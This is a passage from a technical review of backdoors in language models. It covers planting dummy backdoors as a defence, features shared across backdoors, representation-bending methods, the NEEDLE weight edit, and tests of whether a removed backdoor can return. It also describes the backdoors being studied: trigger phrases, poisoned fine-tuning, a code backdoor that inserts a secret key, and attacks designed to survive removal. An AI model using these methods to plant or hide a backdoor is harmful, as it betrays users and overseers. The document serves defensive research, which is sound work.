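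All eight triggers were also sequences of three rare words, so the model could have learned to ignore odd three-word insertions in general, as Bouger and colleagues acknowledge. They tried one different kind of trigger, ten owl emojis, for the positive backdoor. Removing that backdoor noticeably weakened the French switch, but removing the French switch barely affected the positive backdoor. These two backdoors had shown little transfer with three-word triggers, so the test doesn't settle whether the model learned to ignore such insertions in general.

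### The same features in different backdoors

Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, looked for internal mechanisms that different backdoors share. They ran Qwen3-8B and backdoored versions of it on the same triggered prompts, split the hidden states into features with a sparse autoencoder, and listed the ten features that differed most between the original and backdoored models. They tested three backdoors: one made the model answer harmful requests, another made it print a fixed threatening sentence, and the third made it refuse to work without a password.

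Five features appeared on at least two of the three lists. The autoencoder has about 65,000 features, so lists drawn at random would almost never overlap. But each comparison was with the original model, so features that shift under any fine-tuning would also recur across the lists. Li and Kim guard against this by subtracting a copy trained on clean data.

Steering gives better evidence. Mahmoud and colleagues added or subtracted each feature's direction in four backdoored models that were not used to choose the features. The table shows three of the five features. The first figure in each cell is the drop in ASR, in percentage points, when they subtracted the feature from triggered prompts. The second is how often adding it to clean prompts caused the behaviour.

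| Backdoor | Feature 3459 | Feature 25828 | Feature 33881 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmless requests | 0 / 1% | 100 / 39% | 44 / 11% |
| Harmful advice when a country is named | 14 / 78% | 81 / 0% | 79 / 13% |
| Wrong sentiment label, by fine-tuning | 0 / 89% | 0 / 71% | 96 / 76% |
| Wrong sentiment label, by weight editing | 22 / 10% | 5 / 13% | 42 / 30% |

For each of the first three backdoors, removing one feature stops most of the behaviour, but it is not the same feature for all three. The backdoors seem to combine features from a small shared set in different ways, rather than all depending on a single one. Mahmoud and colleagues interpret the features as a change of "behavioural mode".

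The last two rows have the same target behaviour but different installation methods. Weight editing computes a change to a weight matrix directly, without ordinary training on poisoned text. None of the five features cut the weight-edited backdoor's ASR by more than 42 points, so part of what fine-tuned backdoors share may come from fine-tuning itself. Locphylax still removed the weight-edited backdoors it was tested on, perhaps because planting moved them onto a new pathway.

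Mahmoud and colleagues also used the features to stop backdoors from forming, by suppressing the shared directions while the model learns from poisoned data. In Qwen3-8B, this cut the ASR of the harmful-request backdoor from 95% to 3% and of the country backdoor from 89% to 2%. In a smaller Gemma model, the ASR of the country backdoor only fell from 32% to 29%.

One kind of backdoor didn't use the shared features. In an "inductive" backdoor, the model extends a pattern in its training data to new situations. In this case, training examples dated 2027 contained content related to Israel, and the model then favoured Israel when answering unrelated questions with that date. None of the five shared features reliably controlled this behaviour. The two features that did were specific to Hebrew text and Israeli topics.

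### Must the planted backdoor resemble the unknown one?

The form of the dummy's trigger seems to matter little. When it was a biblical style or a sentence pattern instead of "BadMagic", the unknown triggers still ended with an ASR of at most 6.06%.

The behaviour matters much more. In another experiment from *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, the dummy backdoor made the model begin its responses with an insult, while the unknown backdoor made it answer harmful requests.

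| | Unknown trigger's ASR before removal | After removal | Planted trigger's ASR after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.80% | 61.62% | 1.00% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.83% | 48.48% | 2.00% |
| Mistral-7B | 82.83% | 83.84% | 0.50% |

This seems to contradict Locphylax, whose planted reply "What can I say" differed from every backdoor it removed. The timing of the planting might explain the difference. In the insult experiment, the model learned both backdoors in one training run, with examples that linked one trigger to harmful answers and the other to insults, so the training rewarded it for keeping them apart. Locphylax plants its triggers later, when the attacker's examples are no longer in the data, so no example discourages the model from giving the new answer to the old trigger too. Repeating the insult experiment on a model that already contains the attacker's backdoor would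 test this explanation.

Until then, a defender has good reason to plant the behaviour they fear most. If they don't suspect a specific behaviour, they could plant several and remove them together. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* suggests this but warns that it would take more resources and might make the model less useful.

### Backdoors from different hands

In most of these experiments, one team planted both backdoors, often with the same software, training settings and sources of data, so the two may be more alike than a real attacker's and defender's would be. For example, Li and Kim illustrate their method with an attacker who pairs the trigger "BadMagic" with the insult "You are stupid!" and a defender who pairs triggers such as "PurpleWolf" with insults such as "You are garbage!"

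The best evidence from separate teams is that Locphylax succeeded on the two models that other researchers had poisoned through human feedback and released. Gaperon provides weaker evidence because the team that built it overlaps with Bouger and colleagues. Removing Gaperon's original language switches weakened the lower-case backdoor that Bouger and colleagues added later, and removing the lower-case backdoor weakened the switches. Transfer can therefore occur between backdoors planted at different stages of training.

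Bouger and colleagues point out that an attacker who anticipates this defence could design a backdoor whose removal requires internal changes very different from those for a typical planted backdoor. The dummy-backdoor experiments did not test such an attack. Clean-label backdoors would be a natural first case to test, because they rely more on features that the model also uses for ordinary text.

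### If the planted backdoor doesn't come out

A defender who plants a backdoor and fails to remove it makes the model worse. After a backdoor was planted in finished models, they answered 73% to 84% of harmful requests containing the trigger "BadMagic". Planting can also weaken refusal when no trigger is present. In one Qwen model, the share of harmful requests it answered without the trigger rose from 23% to 37%. Removal brought all of these rates down to about 3% or less, but a defender who stopped after planting would be left with the original backdoor and a second one whose trigger is in the defender's records.

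Some precautions take little effort. The defender can keep the original weights, never release the intermediate model, and measure the planted trigger's ASR directly, including for partial and altered versions of the trigger. A harmless planted behaviour, like Locphylax's, limits the damage if some of it remains. Li and Kim's approach avoids this problem because the defender can delete the poisoned copies.

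Removing the planted backdoor is only weak evidence that the unknown one is gone. In the insult experiment, the planted backdoor almost vanished while the unknown one still worked on 48% to 84% of requests. A defender could get better evidence by planting a second backdoor before the removal training, leaving it out of the removal data, and checking whether it disappears too. If it survives, the attacker's backdoor may well have survived too. Its disappearance would be encouraging, but a backdoor planted by the defender may be easier to remove than the attacker's.

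## How the training changes the geometry of representations

A matching loss can fall in several ways. Ideally, the trigger offset shrinks at every layer and on every input. But it may shrink only at the layers where the loss applies, because the model learns to cancel an offset that earlier layers still produce. The loss may also fall only partway while later layers stop responding to the remaining offset, so the behaviour disappears even though the states with and without the trigger still differ. The training can also change the representations of other inputs. When a developer trains harmful requests toward the states that a safety trigger produces, the representations of those requests may collapse into one tight cluster, and those of similar harmless requests may move into it too.

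Measurements of the hidden states can distinguish these outcomes, but ASR alone can't. Here, h and h′ are the hidden states of the original and edited models, and o(x) = h′(x⊕t) − h′(x) is the offset that remains after training. μ_H and μ_B are the edited model's mean states for harmful and harmless requests.

| Measure | Formula | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Offset norm | Average of ‖o(x)‖ | Whether the trigger still moves the states |
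| Projection | v·o(x), for a direction v of length 1 | How much of the movement lies along a direction that matters |
| Within-cluster distance | Average of ‖h′(x) − μ_H‖ over harmful requests | Collapse into one cluster |
| Between-cluster distance | ‖μ_H − μ_B‖ | Whether harmful and harmless requests remain distinct |
| Effective rank | Smallest k with σ₁² + … + σ_k² ≥ τ · (sum of all σ²) | How many directions the remaining offsets occupy |
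| Drift | Average of ‖h′(x) − h(x)‖ over ordinary inputs | Harmless inputs moving along |

The effective rank follows a definition in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The σ are the singular values of a matrix with one offset per row, so σ₁² is the total squared length of the offsets along the strongest direction. τ is a threshold, such as 90%.

Any inserted phrase changes the hidden states, so the trigger's offset norm should be compared with a baseline, such as the offset norm of a random phrase of the same length. The projection also depends on the direction chosen. Projecting onto the ordinary French direction could have missed the French trigger that Kulumba and colleagues studied, so the trigger's own mean offset is a safer choice.

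None of these measures directly shows whether later layers have stopped responding to the triggered state. To test that, a researcher can copy the original model's hidden state on a triggered input into the edited model while it processes the input without the trigger. If the same copy produces the backdoor behaviour in the original model but not in the edited one, the later layers have changed.

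### When the mean offset is zero

Suppose hidden states have two coordinates, the first coordinate is zero for every plain English text, and the model continues in German when that coordinate exceeds 1.5. The trigger shifts hidden states by (5, 0) on average, and training removes exactly this mean shift.

| Text | Offset before | Length | Offset after | Length | Language after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
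| 1 | (5, 2) | 5.4 | (0, 2) | 2 | English |
| 2 | (5, −2) | 5.4 | (0, −2) | 2 | English |
| 3 | (7, 0) | 7 | (2, 0) | 2 | German |
| 4 | (3, 0) | 3 | (−2, 0) | 2 | English |

The mean offset is now zero, and so is the mean projection onto the old trigger direction. The average squared distance has fallen by 86%, from 29 to 4. But every text still has an offset of length 2, and the backdoor still works on text 3, so the attack success rate (ASR) is 25%.

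Training raised the effective rank at τ = 90% from 1 to 2. Before training, one direction accounted for 93% of the squared length, and afterwards two directions accounted for half each. The trigger is no stronger than before, but deleting one more direction would not finish removing it, because the other would remain. A defender should check the individual offsets, especially the largest, as well as their mean.

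### Pushing harmful states away

Much of what researchers know about reshaping hidden states comes from defences against jailbreaks. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, built on the LoRRA method and trained models so that harmful text no longer produced its original states. Their loss is

c_s · ReLU( cos( h_θ(x), h₀(x) ) ) on harmful text, plus c_r · ‖h_θ(x) − h₀(x)‖ on ordinary text.

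ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so training stops pushing the new state away from the old one once the two are at right angles. The weights c_s and c_r follow the same schedule as in SafeReAct.

Zou and colleagues often trained on the harmful answer without the request, because a chat model would refuse most harmful requests and never reach the states that lead to a harmful answer. Averaged over ten test conditions, nine of them attacks, the rate of compliance with harmful requests fell from 76.7% to 9.8% for Mistral-7B and from 38.1% to 3.8% for Llama-3-8B. Helpfulness on MT-Bench hardly changed, falling from 7.60 to 7.53 and from 8.05 to 8.00, respectively.

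The loss doesn't specify where the harmful states should go. A 4,096-dimensional space has 4,095 independent directions perpendicular to the original state, and the model may produce nonsense instead of a refusal. Nonsense is acceptable when the aim is to stop a harmful answer. But this would be a poor way to remove an attacker's trigger, because pushing triggered states away from their old positions could cause trigger shifting, as gradient ascent on outputs does.

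### Arranging harmful and harmless states into groups

Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, added a term that gathers harmful states together. For safe text x_s and unsafe text x_u, their method, RepBend, minimises

½ ‖h_θ(x_s) − h₀(x_s)‖ − α ‖h_θ(x_u) − h₀(x_u)‖ − β · S + γ · KL.

S is the cosine similarity between the states of two texts with harmful requests, averaged over all pairs of such texts in the batch. The KL term keeps the model's output probabilities on safe text close to the original ones.

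Across eight jailbreak attacks, the average success rate fell from 60.64% to about 3.2% for Mistral-7B and from 34.00% to 3.13% for Llama-3-8B. With circuit breakers trained in the same setup, the rates were 19.19% and 8.56%. On harmless prompts that superficially resemble jailbreaks, Llama-3-8B's compliance fell only from 92.0% to 89.2%, but Gemma-2-2B's fell from 98.8% to 82.8%.

Yousefpour and colleagues also measured the distance between the clusters of harmful and harmless states, using 1,000 prompts of each kind. The clusters were further apart after training, although no term in the loss compares harmful states with harmless ones. When the researchers forced the trained model to begin its response with a compliant phrase, it continued with random tokens.

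The term with α has no lower limit, since training can always push the harmful states further away. Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, point out that this makes RepBend hard to tune and requires a careful stopping rule. They use a triplet loss, which compares two distances and stops at a margin:

- for harmful text, ReLU( d(h_θ(x), μ) − d(h_θ(x), h₀(x)) + m )
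- for harmless text, ReLU( d(h_θ(x), h₀(x)) − d(h_θ(x), μ) + m′ )

Here d is a distance, μ is the mean of the new harmful states in the batch, and m and m′ are the margins. If m is 2 and a harmful state lies 1 unit from μ, its loss reaches zero once the state is 3 units from its original position. A KL term again preserves outputs on harmless text.

| Change that lowers the loss | Circuit breakers | RepBend | Triplet loss |
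|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless states stay where they were | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harmful states leave their old positions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harmful states gather together | No | Yes | Yes |
| Harmful and harmless states move apart | No | No | Yes |

Simko and colleagues combined this loss with a search for harmful states, in which they inserted a small network at a random layer and trained it to elicit harmful answers. They report that, on Llama-3-8B, the success rate fell from 29% to 5% for attacks on the input embeddings and from 14% to 0% for a strong attack on the prompt text.

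Pulling the representations of harmful requests together suits a safety trigger, because all of those requests should lead to a refusal. When the goal is to remove an attacker's trigger, the representations of triggered inputs should not be clustered this way, because each input needs its own answer. They should end up as spread out as the representations of the same inputs without the trigger.

### Limiting movement along refusal directions

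A developer can also leave most of the space free and protect only the part that matters for refusal. Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, freeze the model and learn small edits to its hidden states, which turn h into h̃. They minimise

L_task + λ · E ‖P(h̃ − h)‖²,

where L_task is the loss on the new task and P projects onto a subspace of refusal directions. If refusal lies along the second of two coordinates, an edit of (3, 4) costs 16 for the second coordinate and nothing for the first.

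To see what needed protecting, Asif and Amiri fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on just 10 harmful examples. As training went on, the representations of harmful requests projected less and less onto the original refusal subspace. The researchers also recomputed the subspace at later checkpoints and found that it had rotated. Compliance with harmful requests rose meanwhile, which fits their explanation but doesn't show that the rotation caused it.

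They then compared four methods on the same model after training on the 10 examples.

| Method | Harmful requests answered (AdvBench) | Accuracy in grade-school mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 70.5% | 76.0% |
| Circuit breakers | 23.0% | 73.0% |
| RepBend | 12.0% | 70.5% |
| RefusalGuard | 0.85% | 67.0% |

The ranking for safety is exactly the reverse of the ranking for mathematics, so better protection comes with worse mathematics performance. RefusalGuard's penalty also covers only the edit made at each layer, so an edit outside the refusal subspace at one layer can still change the refusal component at later layers.

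### NEEDLE: deleting a direction without training

NEEDLE, the weight-editing method of Kim and colleagues, deals with both problems at once: it deletes a known trigger's direction and corrects the damage to refusal layer by layer. Let W be the matrix through which an attention step or MLP writes its output into the hidden state, and b the backdoor direction, scaled to length 1. The simplest way to stop W from writing along b is

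W′ = W − b(bᵀW).

If b overlaps with the refusal directions, this also removes part of what W writes along those. NEEDLE instead uses

W′ = W − u(bᵀW) / ‖u‖², where u = b − R(Rᵀb).

The columns of R are four mutually perpendicular refusal directions, so u is the part of b perpendicular to all four. The new matrix's output has no component along b, and its component along each column of R is unchanged.

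For example, with a single refusal direction (1, 0), a backdoor direction b = (0.6, 0.8) and a layer output of (2, 1), simple deletion gives (0.8, −0.6), which cuts the refusal component from 2 to 0.8. NEEDLE gives (2, −1.5), which keeps the refusal component at 2. Neither result has a component along b, but NEEDLE moves the output by 2.5 units instead of 2. This extra movement grows as the directions overlap more. For a backdoor that makes the model insult the user, the average overlap was 0.40 in Gemma-3-4B and 0.59 in Qwen3-4B. The overlap was higher for a backdoor that makes the model refuse harmless requests.

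NEEDLE edits layers 12 to 34 in order. After each edit, it reruns the model and fits a small correction to the MLP's output matrix, so that the states keep their original refusal components despite the earlier edits. It computes the edits and corrections in closed form, without gradient training.

Kim and colleagues tested three behaviours, each with two triggers and two models. The fairest comparison is with OSFT, the fine-tuning method that also uses the real trigger.

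| Triggered behaviour | ASR after NEEDLE | ASR after OSFT |
|---|---|---|
| Insulting the user | 0.5–3.0% | 0–1.0% |
| Refusing harmless requests | 0–15.5% | 0.5% |
| Inserting a secret key into code | 0% | 84.0–91.5% |

On average, NEEDLE left an attack success rate of 1.67% on Gemma and 5.00% on Qwen, compared with more than 29% for OSFT on both. OSFT's high average comes entirely from the code backdoor, which may be due to its training data. OSFT trained on the same 100 general instructions for every backdoor, but the secret key appears only when a triggered prompt asks for code, so most of the examples gave OSFT little to correct. For this backdoor, NEEDLE estimated its direction from coding prompts. Training OSFT on triggered coding requests would make the comparison fairer.

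NEEDLE shows that a defender who knows the trigger doesn't necessarily need gradient training to remove a backdoor with a fixed output. It also changed ordinary behaviour much less than OSFT did. On prompts without the trigger, the KL divergence between the outputs before and after removal was 0.03 on Gemma and 0.11 on Qwen, versus 0.50 and 0.55 for OSFT. The comparison doesn't show whether training is worse in general, because OSFT has no retention loss and Kim and colleagues did not test state matching.

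The side effects were usually small, but they varied. NEEDLE reduced general ability by less than 1% on average. The share of harmful answers rose by about 4 percentage points on Gemma and fell by about 4 on Qwen, and the largest rise was 9 points. For one insult backdoor in Gemma, the share rose by 5.8 points with NEEDLE and 14.0 with simple deletion, so protecting refusal reduced this side effect but did not eliminate it.

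The choice of tokens also mattered. When Kim and colleagues estimated the insult direction at the last token of the prompt, simple deletion left an ASR of 100% on Gemma and 9% on Qwen. Averaging over all the answer tokens instead lowered the ASR to 5.5% and 2.5%. For a backdoor like this, a matching loss or a measurement that uses only the last prompt token could miss most of the relevant information. However, states averaged over the answer also reflect the answer's content. When the researchers translated the direction back into words, they got "stupid" and "idiots" as well as "Bad", a fragment of the trigger "BadMagic". Deleting the direction may therefore work partly by making the insult harder to write.

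### Refusal that attaches to harmless cues

Training a model to refuse can create something close to an accidental backdoor. A request for help with a fake testimonial video contains a harmful element, the deception, and harmless phrases such as "can you help me" and "create a video". If every such example ends in a refusal, the model can learn to refuse when it sees the harmless parts. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having GPT-4o rewrite harmful training requests to remove the harmful intent and keep everything else.

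A version of Llama-3 that had already been trained to stop refusing refused 3.6% of the rewritten requests. After training on harmful requests and refusals alone, it refused all of them. When general harmless examples made up 80% of the loss's weight, it still refused 71.4%. With looser rewrites that dropped more of the original details, the rate fell to 45.4%, so refusal depended partly on how similar a request was to the training requests.

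Training can make a model refuse a harmless request because its topic and wording resemble those of harmful ones. Suppose the first coordinate of a hidden state represents topic and wording, and the second represents harmful intent. Harmful training requests lie at (4, 3), general harmless ones at (0, 0), and a harmful request rewritten to be harmless at (4, 0). The direction from the harmless training group to the harmful one, scaled to length 1, is (0.8, 0.6). Along this direction, harmful requests score 5 and general harmless ones 0. If the model refuses every request that scores above the midpoint of 2.5, it also refuses the rewritten request, which scores 3.2 although its harmful intent is zero.

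When the developer adds an equal number of rewritten requests to the harmless group, the group's mean moves to (2, 0), and the difference between the group means points along (2, 3). Along this direction, the rewritten request scores 2.2, below the threshold of about 2.9, so the model answers it. Harmful requests score 4.7, so the model still refuses them. Adding any number of cake recipes at (0, 0) couldn't have produced this correction.

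Xue and colleagues tried the same remedy, replacing about 22,000 general examples with 248 based on the rewritten requests.

| | Before refusal training | With general harmless examples | With rewritten requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics refused | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Database questions refused | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| General dialogue refused | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| Harmless requests that look harmful, refused | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
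| Harmful requests answered (SorryBench) | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

The remedy greatly reduced over-refusal, but the model complied with more harmful requests and still refused well over half of the most misleading harmless ones. The same lesson should apply to the retention set in safety-trigger training.

Xue and colleagues also compared Llama-2's hidden states from layer 15 onward. The hidden states for harmless questions were more similar to those for the rewritten requests when the model refused the questions than when it answered them. This fits the explanation, but states in late layers may be similar only because the model is about to refuse in both cases. The rewriting and retraining experiments are stronger evidence.

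How often a model refuses harmless prompts also depends on the training method. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) found that Gemma-2-9B refused 36.0% of harmless but alarming-looking prompts after ordinary fine-tuning, and 0.8% when the training answers explained why a request was safe or harmful. The gap was smaller for Llama-3.1-8B, which refused 59.6% after ordinary fine-tuning and 42.8% after training with explanations.

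### What researchers have measured after removing a backdoor

Apart from NEEDLE, the methods above train models to resist jailbreaks or harmful fine-tuning, so we can only infer how their results apply to backdoor removal. The same limit applies to the most detailed measurements of how refusal training changes hidden states. Pan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse jailbreaks and fitted a linear map from each layer's old states to its new ones. The change had an effective rank of 1 in the first ten layers, and the rank peaked around layer 20. With ordinary fine-tuning, the rank returned to 1 at the last layer, but with preference training (DPO) it kept rising. A single direction can therefore describe the change well only at some layers.

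Nguyen and colleagues found that training moved the refusal direction away from the base model's in all three models they studied. Different training methods also produced different directions. A low projection onto the old refusal direction could therefore mean either that refusal has weakened or that the model now represents it along another direction. To tell which, a researcher has to recompute the direction after training.

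Direct measurements after backdoor removal are much scarcer. Kim and colleagues recorded Gemma's states at layer 30, where the insult trigger had moved them by about 39 standard deviations along the backdoor direction. After NEEDLE, triggered states returned to the position of plain ones along that direction. NEEDLE was largely designed to do this, so the result is weak evidence that the whole offset is gone. Within the refusal subspace, triggered states moved closer to plain ones but didn't reach them, even though only 3% of triggered prompts still produced the insult. DeCNIP also largely disabled the backdoor but left part of its offset.

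Bouger and colleagues also measured activations after removal, but their CASD score compares the effects of two removals and doesn't measure the distance between activations on triggered and plain inputs. Even less is known about state matching, because Chapagain and colleagues train hidden states to align but report only how the model classifies texts. Dropping the alignment term made little difference to those results, but it is unclear whether the states aligned without it or had never aligned much with it.

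No one seems to have published measurements of the offset's norm, its variation between prompts or its effective rank before and after state matching on a planted backdoor, or of drift on harmless inputs that closely resemble the triggered ones. A researcher who planted the backdoor already has the trigger and both versions of the model, so these measurements would only require running each version on the same inputs with and without the trigger.

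## Testing whether the triggered behaviour is gone

Researchers usually judge a defence by how much it lowers the attack success rate (ASR). ASR is measured on a limited number of inputs, nearly always with one form of the trigger, and it counts only the output the attacker wanted. A model with an ASR of zero can still misbehave occasionally, respond to a slightly different trigger, or give useless answers whenever the trigger appears. Checking for these failures takes several tests.

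| Test | What a pass shows |
|---|---|
| Original trigger on new inputs | The attacker's output is now rare for this trigger |
| Variants and parts of the trigger | The model has learned to ignore more than one exact string |
| New topics, formats and languages | The repair holds outside the data used for it |
| Quality of triggered answers | The model answers as it would without the trigger |
| Harmful requests without the trigger | The attacker's behaviour hasn't spread to plain inputs |
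| Ordinary ability and over-refusal | The repair hasn't damaged the rest of the model |
| Brief further fine-tuning | The behaviour is no easier to bring back than to teach to a clean model |
| Hidden states | The trigger no longer moves the measured states more than a harmless phrase does |

### The original trigger

Suppose a backdoored model gives the attacker's output on 95 of 100 triggered inputs before removal and on none of 100 afterwards. If the true attack success rate (ASR) is now p, the chance of seeing no successes in 100 independent trials is (1 − p)^100, which is 5% when p is 2.95%. The test therefore rules out only rates above about 3% with 95% confidence. Ruling out rates above 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials with no successes.

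The calculation assumes that the tester samples replies as users would. Language models normally pick each word at random according to its probability. A tester who always takes the most probable word could see the attacker's output in 0 of 100 replies from a model that gives it 10% of the time in normal use.

### Variants, parts and alternative triggers

Fragments of a trigger often set off a backdoor, so a tester should also try parts of the phrase, misspellings and synonyms, and move the trigger to other positions in the prompt. Li and colleagues, who designed the pruning method DeCNIP, found that other words substituted for the triggers also activated the backdoors in their language models.

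If the trigger has a meaning, variants that differ more from it can also activate the backdoor. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built a collection of about 800 backdoored models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, for testing ways to find triggers. One trigger was a set of phrases for Joe Biden, such as "POTUS Joe". In Llama-3.1-8B, phrases about Donald Trump and Barack Obama, which were not in the planted set, activated the backdoor on up to 97% of prompts. A defender who had trained this model to ignore Biden's names would also need to test phrases about other politicians.

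*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* studies "alternative triggers", inputs that differ from the training trigger but lead to the same output. All of its models are image classifiers of two standard designs. Two published defences, tested on a ten-class task, reduced the original trigger's attack success rate to between 8% and 21%, where chance is 10%. Alternative triggers still produced the attacker's class for 63% to 87% of images.

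The paper also gives a theoretical argument, which it presents as a proof, that planting a backdoor inevitably creates alternative triggers. The argument depends on several assumptions. A classifier compresses each image into a much shorter list of features, so many different changes to an image can shift the features in the same way. If the trigger works mainly by shifting them in one direction, any other change that causes the same shift should also favour the attacker's class. This makes alternative triggers likely, but it doesn't prove that every repaired model has one.

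Some of the 63% to 87% may reflect the general fragility of image classifiers. The researchers used the model's weights to compute a separate change for each image. Such changes can also fool classifiers that never had a backdoor, and *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* does not report testing this on clean models. There seem to be no comparable figures for language models after a backdoor is removed.

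### New topics, formats and languages

A repair can also be limited to contexts like those in the removal data. If that data is all English web text, the trigger might still work in a German email or a code comment. A tester can check for this by placing the trigger in prompts with other subjects, formats and languages, and by translating the trigger itself if it has a meaning.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) show how much a change of format can matter, although most of their models had no planted trigger. They fine-tuned models on narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, which can cause general misbehaviour. They tested three remedies for this: mixing in harmless data, training on harmless data afterwards, and inoculation prompting, which ties the behaviour to a system prompt.

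All three remedies gave good results on standard questions, but the misbehaviour often returned when the questions resembled the bad training data. When insecure code made up 20% of the mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard questions, but the rate was 22.3% when the system prompt told it to write its answer as a Python string. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were poisonous recipes, all for fish. The model answered normally when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

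Training on harmless data afterwards worked much better. After 10,000 harmless examples, GPT-4o's rate of unwanted behaviour with the Python prompt was 0.41%, still about ten times the rate without it. Some models trained with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" returned to the unwanted character even when told never to adopt unexpected characters.

A tester looking for a secret phrase would not find one in these models, because prompts that broadly resemble the training data trigger the behaviour. A tester who knows something about the suspect data should build its subjects, layout and system prompts into the test questions. The tests should take the removal data into account too. For example, if every removal example had the same system prompt, the tester should also try the trigger without that prompt.

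### The quality of triggered answers

In the example above, ASR fell from 95% to 0 in 100 trials. Suppose the tester also grades the answers and finds that 40 of the 100 triggered answers are useful, compared with 90 of 100 answers to the same questions without the trigger. The gap is 50 percentage points, give or take about 11, so chance can't explain it. ASR can't detect this kind of trigger shifting, where the attacker's output is gone but the trigger still spoils more than half of the answers that would have been useful.

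An experiment in 2026 found gaps of this size. A researcher fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-Chat to reply "I am sorry. I cannot help with that" whenever the prompt contained "Current Year: 2024", then tried two published ways of disabling the backdoor. One switches off the attention heads that contribute most to the backdoor. The other computes a "backdoor vector" from those heads and subtracts it from the hidden states at one layer. Another model graded the replies as good, strange, wrong or refused. Of 280 grades checked by hand, 95.4% were correct.

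| Subtracting the backdoor vector | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in ASR | 75% | 95% |
| Good answers without the trigger | 73.8% | 65.6% |
| Good answers with the trigger, at the best layer | 20.7% | 30.5% |
| Share of good answers restored | 28% | 46% |

Much of the difference came from small changes of wording, because ASR counted only the exact sentence. When the researcher subtracted the vector at layer 20 of Llama-2, where ASR was lowest, 69.5% of the replies were "Sorry. I can not help with that", and none of these counted as a successful attack. Subtracting it at layer 11 gave about ten times as many good answers, so choosing the layer by ASR led to a much worse repair. Switching off 32 heads in Llama-2 lowered ASR to about 65%, but the model still refused about 99% of the triggered prompts.

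Neither method involves training, so these figures don't measure how well state matching works. But any method has the same scoring problem, and exact matching ought to be easy when the backdoor's output is a fixed refusal.

ASR can also overstate how often the backdoor still works. When Hughes and colleagues deleted 90% of the weights in models with a backdoor for negative sentiment, the models did no better than guessing on knowledge questions, but ASR rose from 46% to between 61% and 81%. The backdoor may have survived, as they conclude, or the model that judged the answers may have misclassified broken text as negative. Reading a sample of the answers would help settle such cases.

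If a backdoor switches off refusal, a repaired model should refuse harmful requests that contain the trigger. The tester also needs to try harmless requests with the trigger, because a model that refuses everything containing the trigger would pass a test made up only of harmful requests.

### Side effects without the trigger

The next two tests use no trigger. The tester first sends harmful requests to check that the attacker's behaviour hasn't spread, then harmless requests and ordinary ability tests. In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) ran all of these on models repaired with BEEAR, the method that trains against one shared perturbation. The arrows show scores before and after the repair.

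| What the backdoor does | ASR with the trigger | XSTest | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers harmful requests | 79.4% → 18.2% | 58.8 → 48.4 | 40.0 → 36.7 |
| Answers harmful requests, planted with harmless-looking data | 67.3% → 42.0% | 86.8 → 65.2 | 43.8 → 39.8 |
| Ignores the limits in its system prompt | 85.4% → 0.5% | 69.6 → 10.8 | 38.8 → 36.0 |
| Writes gibberish | 100% → 2.0% | 88.4 → 80.8 | 39.7 → 11.9 |

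XSTest measures over-refusal and MMLU-Pro measures knowledge, and higher is better on both. The last two repairs have the best ASR of the four, but one left the model with severe over-refusal and the other destroyed most of the model's measured knowledge. In the second row, the share of harmful requests that the model answered without the trigger rose from 14.3% to 23.0%, so the repair made the model less safe for ordinary users.

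Ideally, the tester should also have the model's scores from before the backdoor was planted and compare these scores with them, because planting a backdoor can do damage too. Hughes and colleagues found that some of their models with a backdoor meant to disable refusal answered 23% to 45% of harmful requests even without the trigger.

Looking at each ability test separately also helps. In *ToxScreen*, the backdoored models' average scores on four benchmarks stayed within about 2.5 percentage points of those of matching clean models. But their scores on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, changed by up to 10 points, falling for backdoors that suppressed refusal and rising for those that changed sentiment.

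### Bringing the behaviour back

A backdoor can be inactive but still present in the weights. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) makes this point about methods that reach a very low attack success rate, and proposes briefly retuning repaired models to see whether the backdoor returns. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) warns that attackers can reactivate leftover features in supposedly purified models with access only to the models' answers.

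*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports a test of how easily a backdoor returns after repair. The researchers repaired copies of a backdoored LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that describes images, using two pruning methods and the paper's own method, OrthoPurify. They then fine-tuned each repaired copy on 10 to 500 poisoned examples. After pruning, 50 examples were enough to bring back a high attack success rate (ASR). After OrthoPurify, ASR rose much more slowly.

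Fifty examples might also be enough to plant a new backdoor in a model that never had one. Planted safety triggers in language models sometimes needed only 10 to 20. The test therefore needs a clean model as a control, and the comparison in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models* was with a backdoored model that had received no defence. OrthoPurify's slower curve could mean that it removed more of the backdoor, or that it made the model harder to train in that direction. A useful version of the test would have three steps:

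1. Fine-tune one copy of the repaired model on ordinary data without the trigger, and measure ASR at several points along the way.
2. Fine-tune other copies on a few triggered examples, such as 10, 20 and 50.
3. Repeat the second step on a similar model that never had the backdoor.

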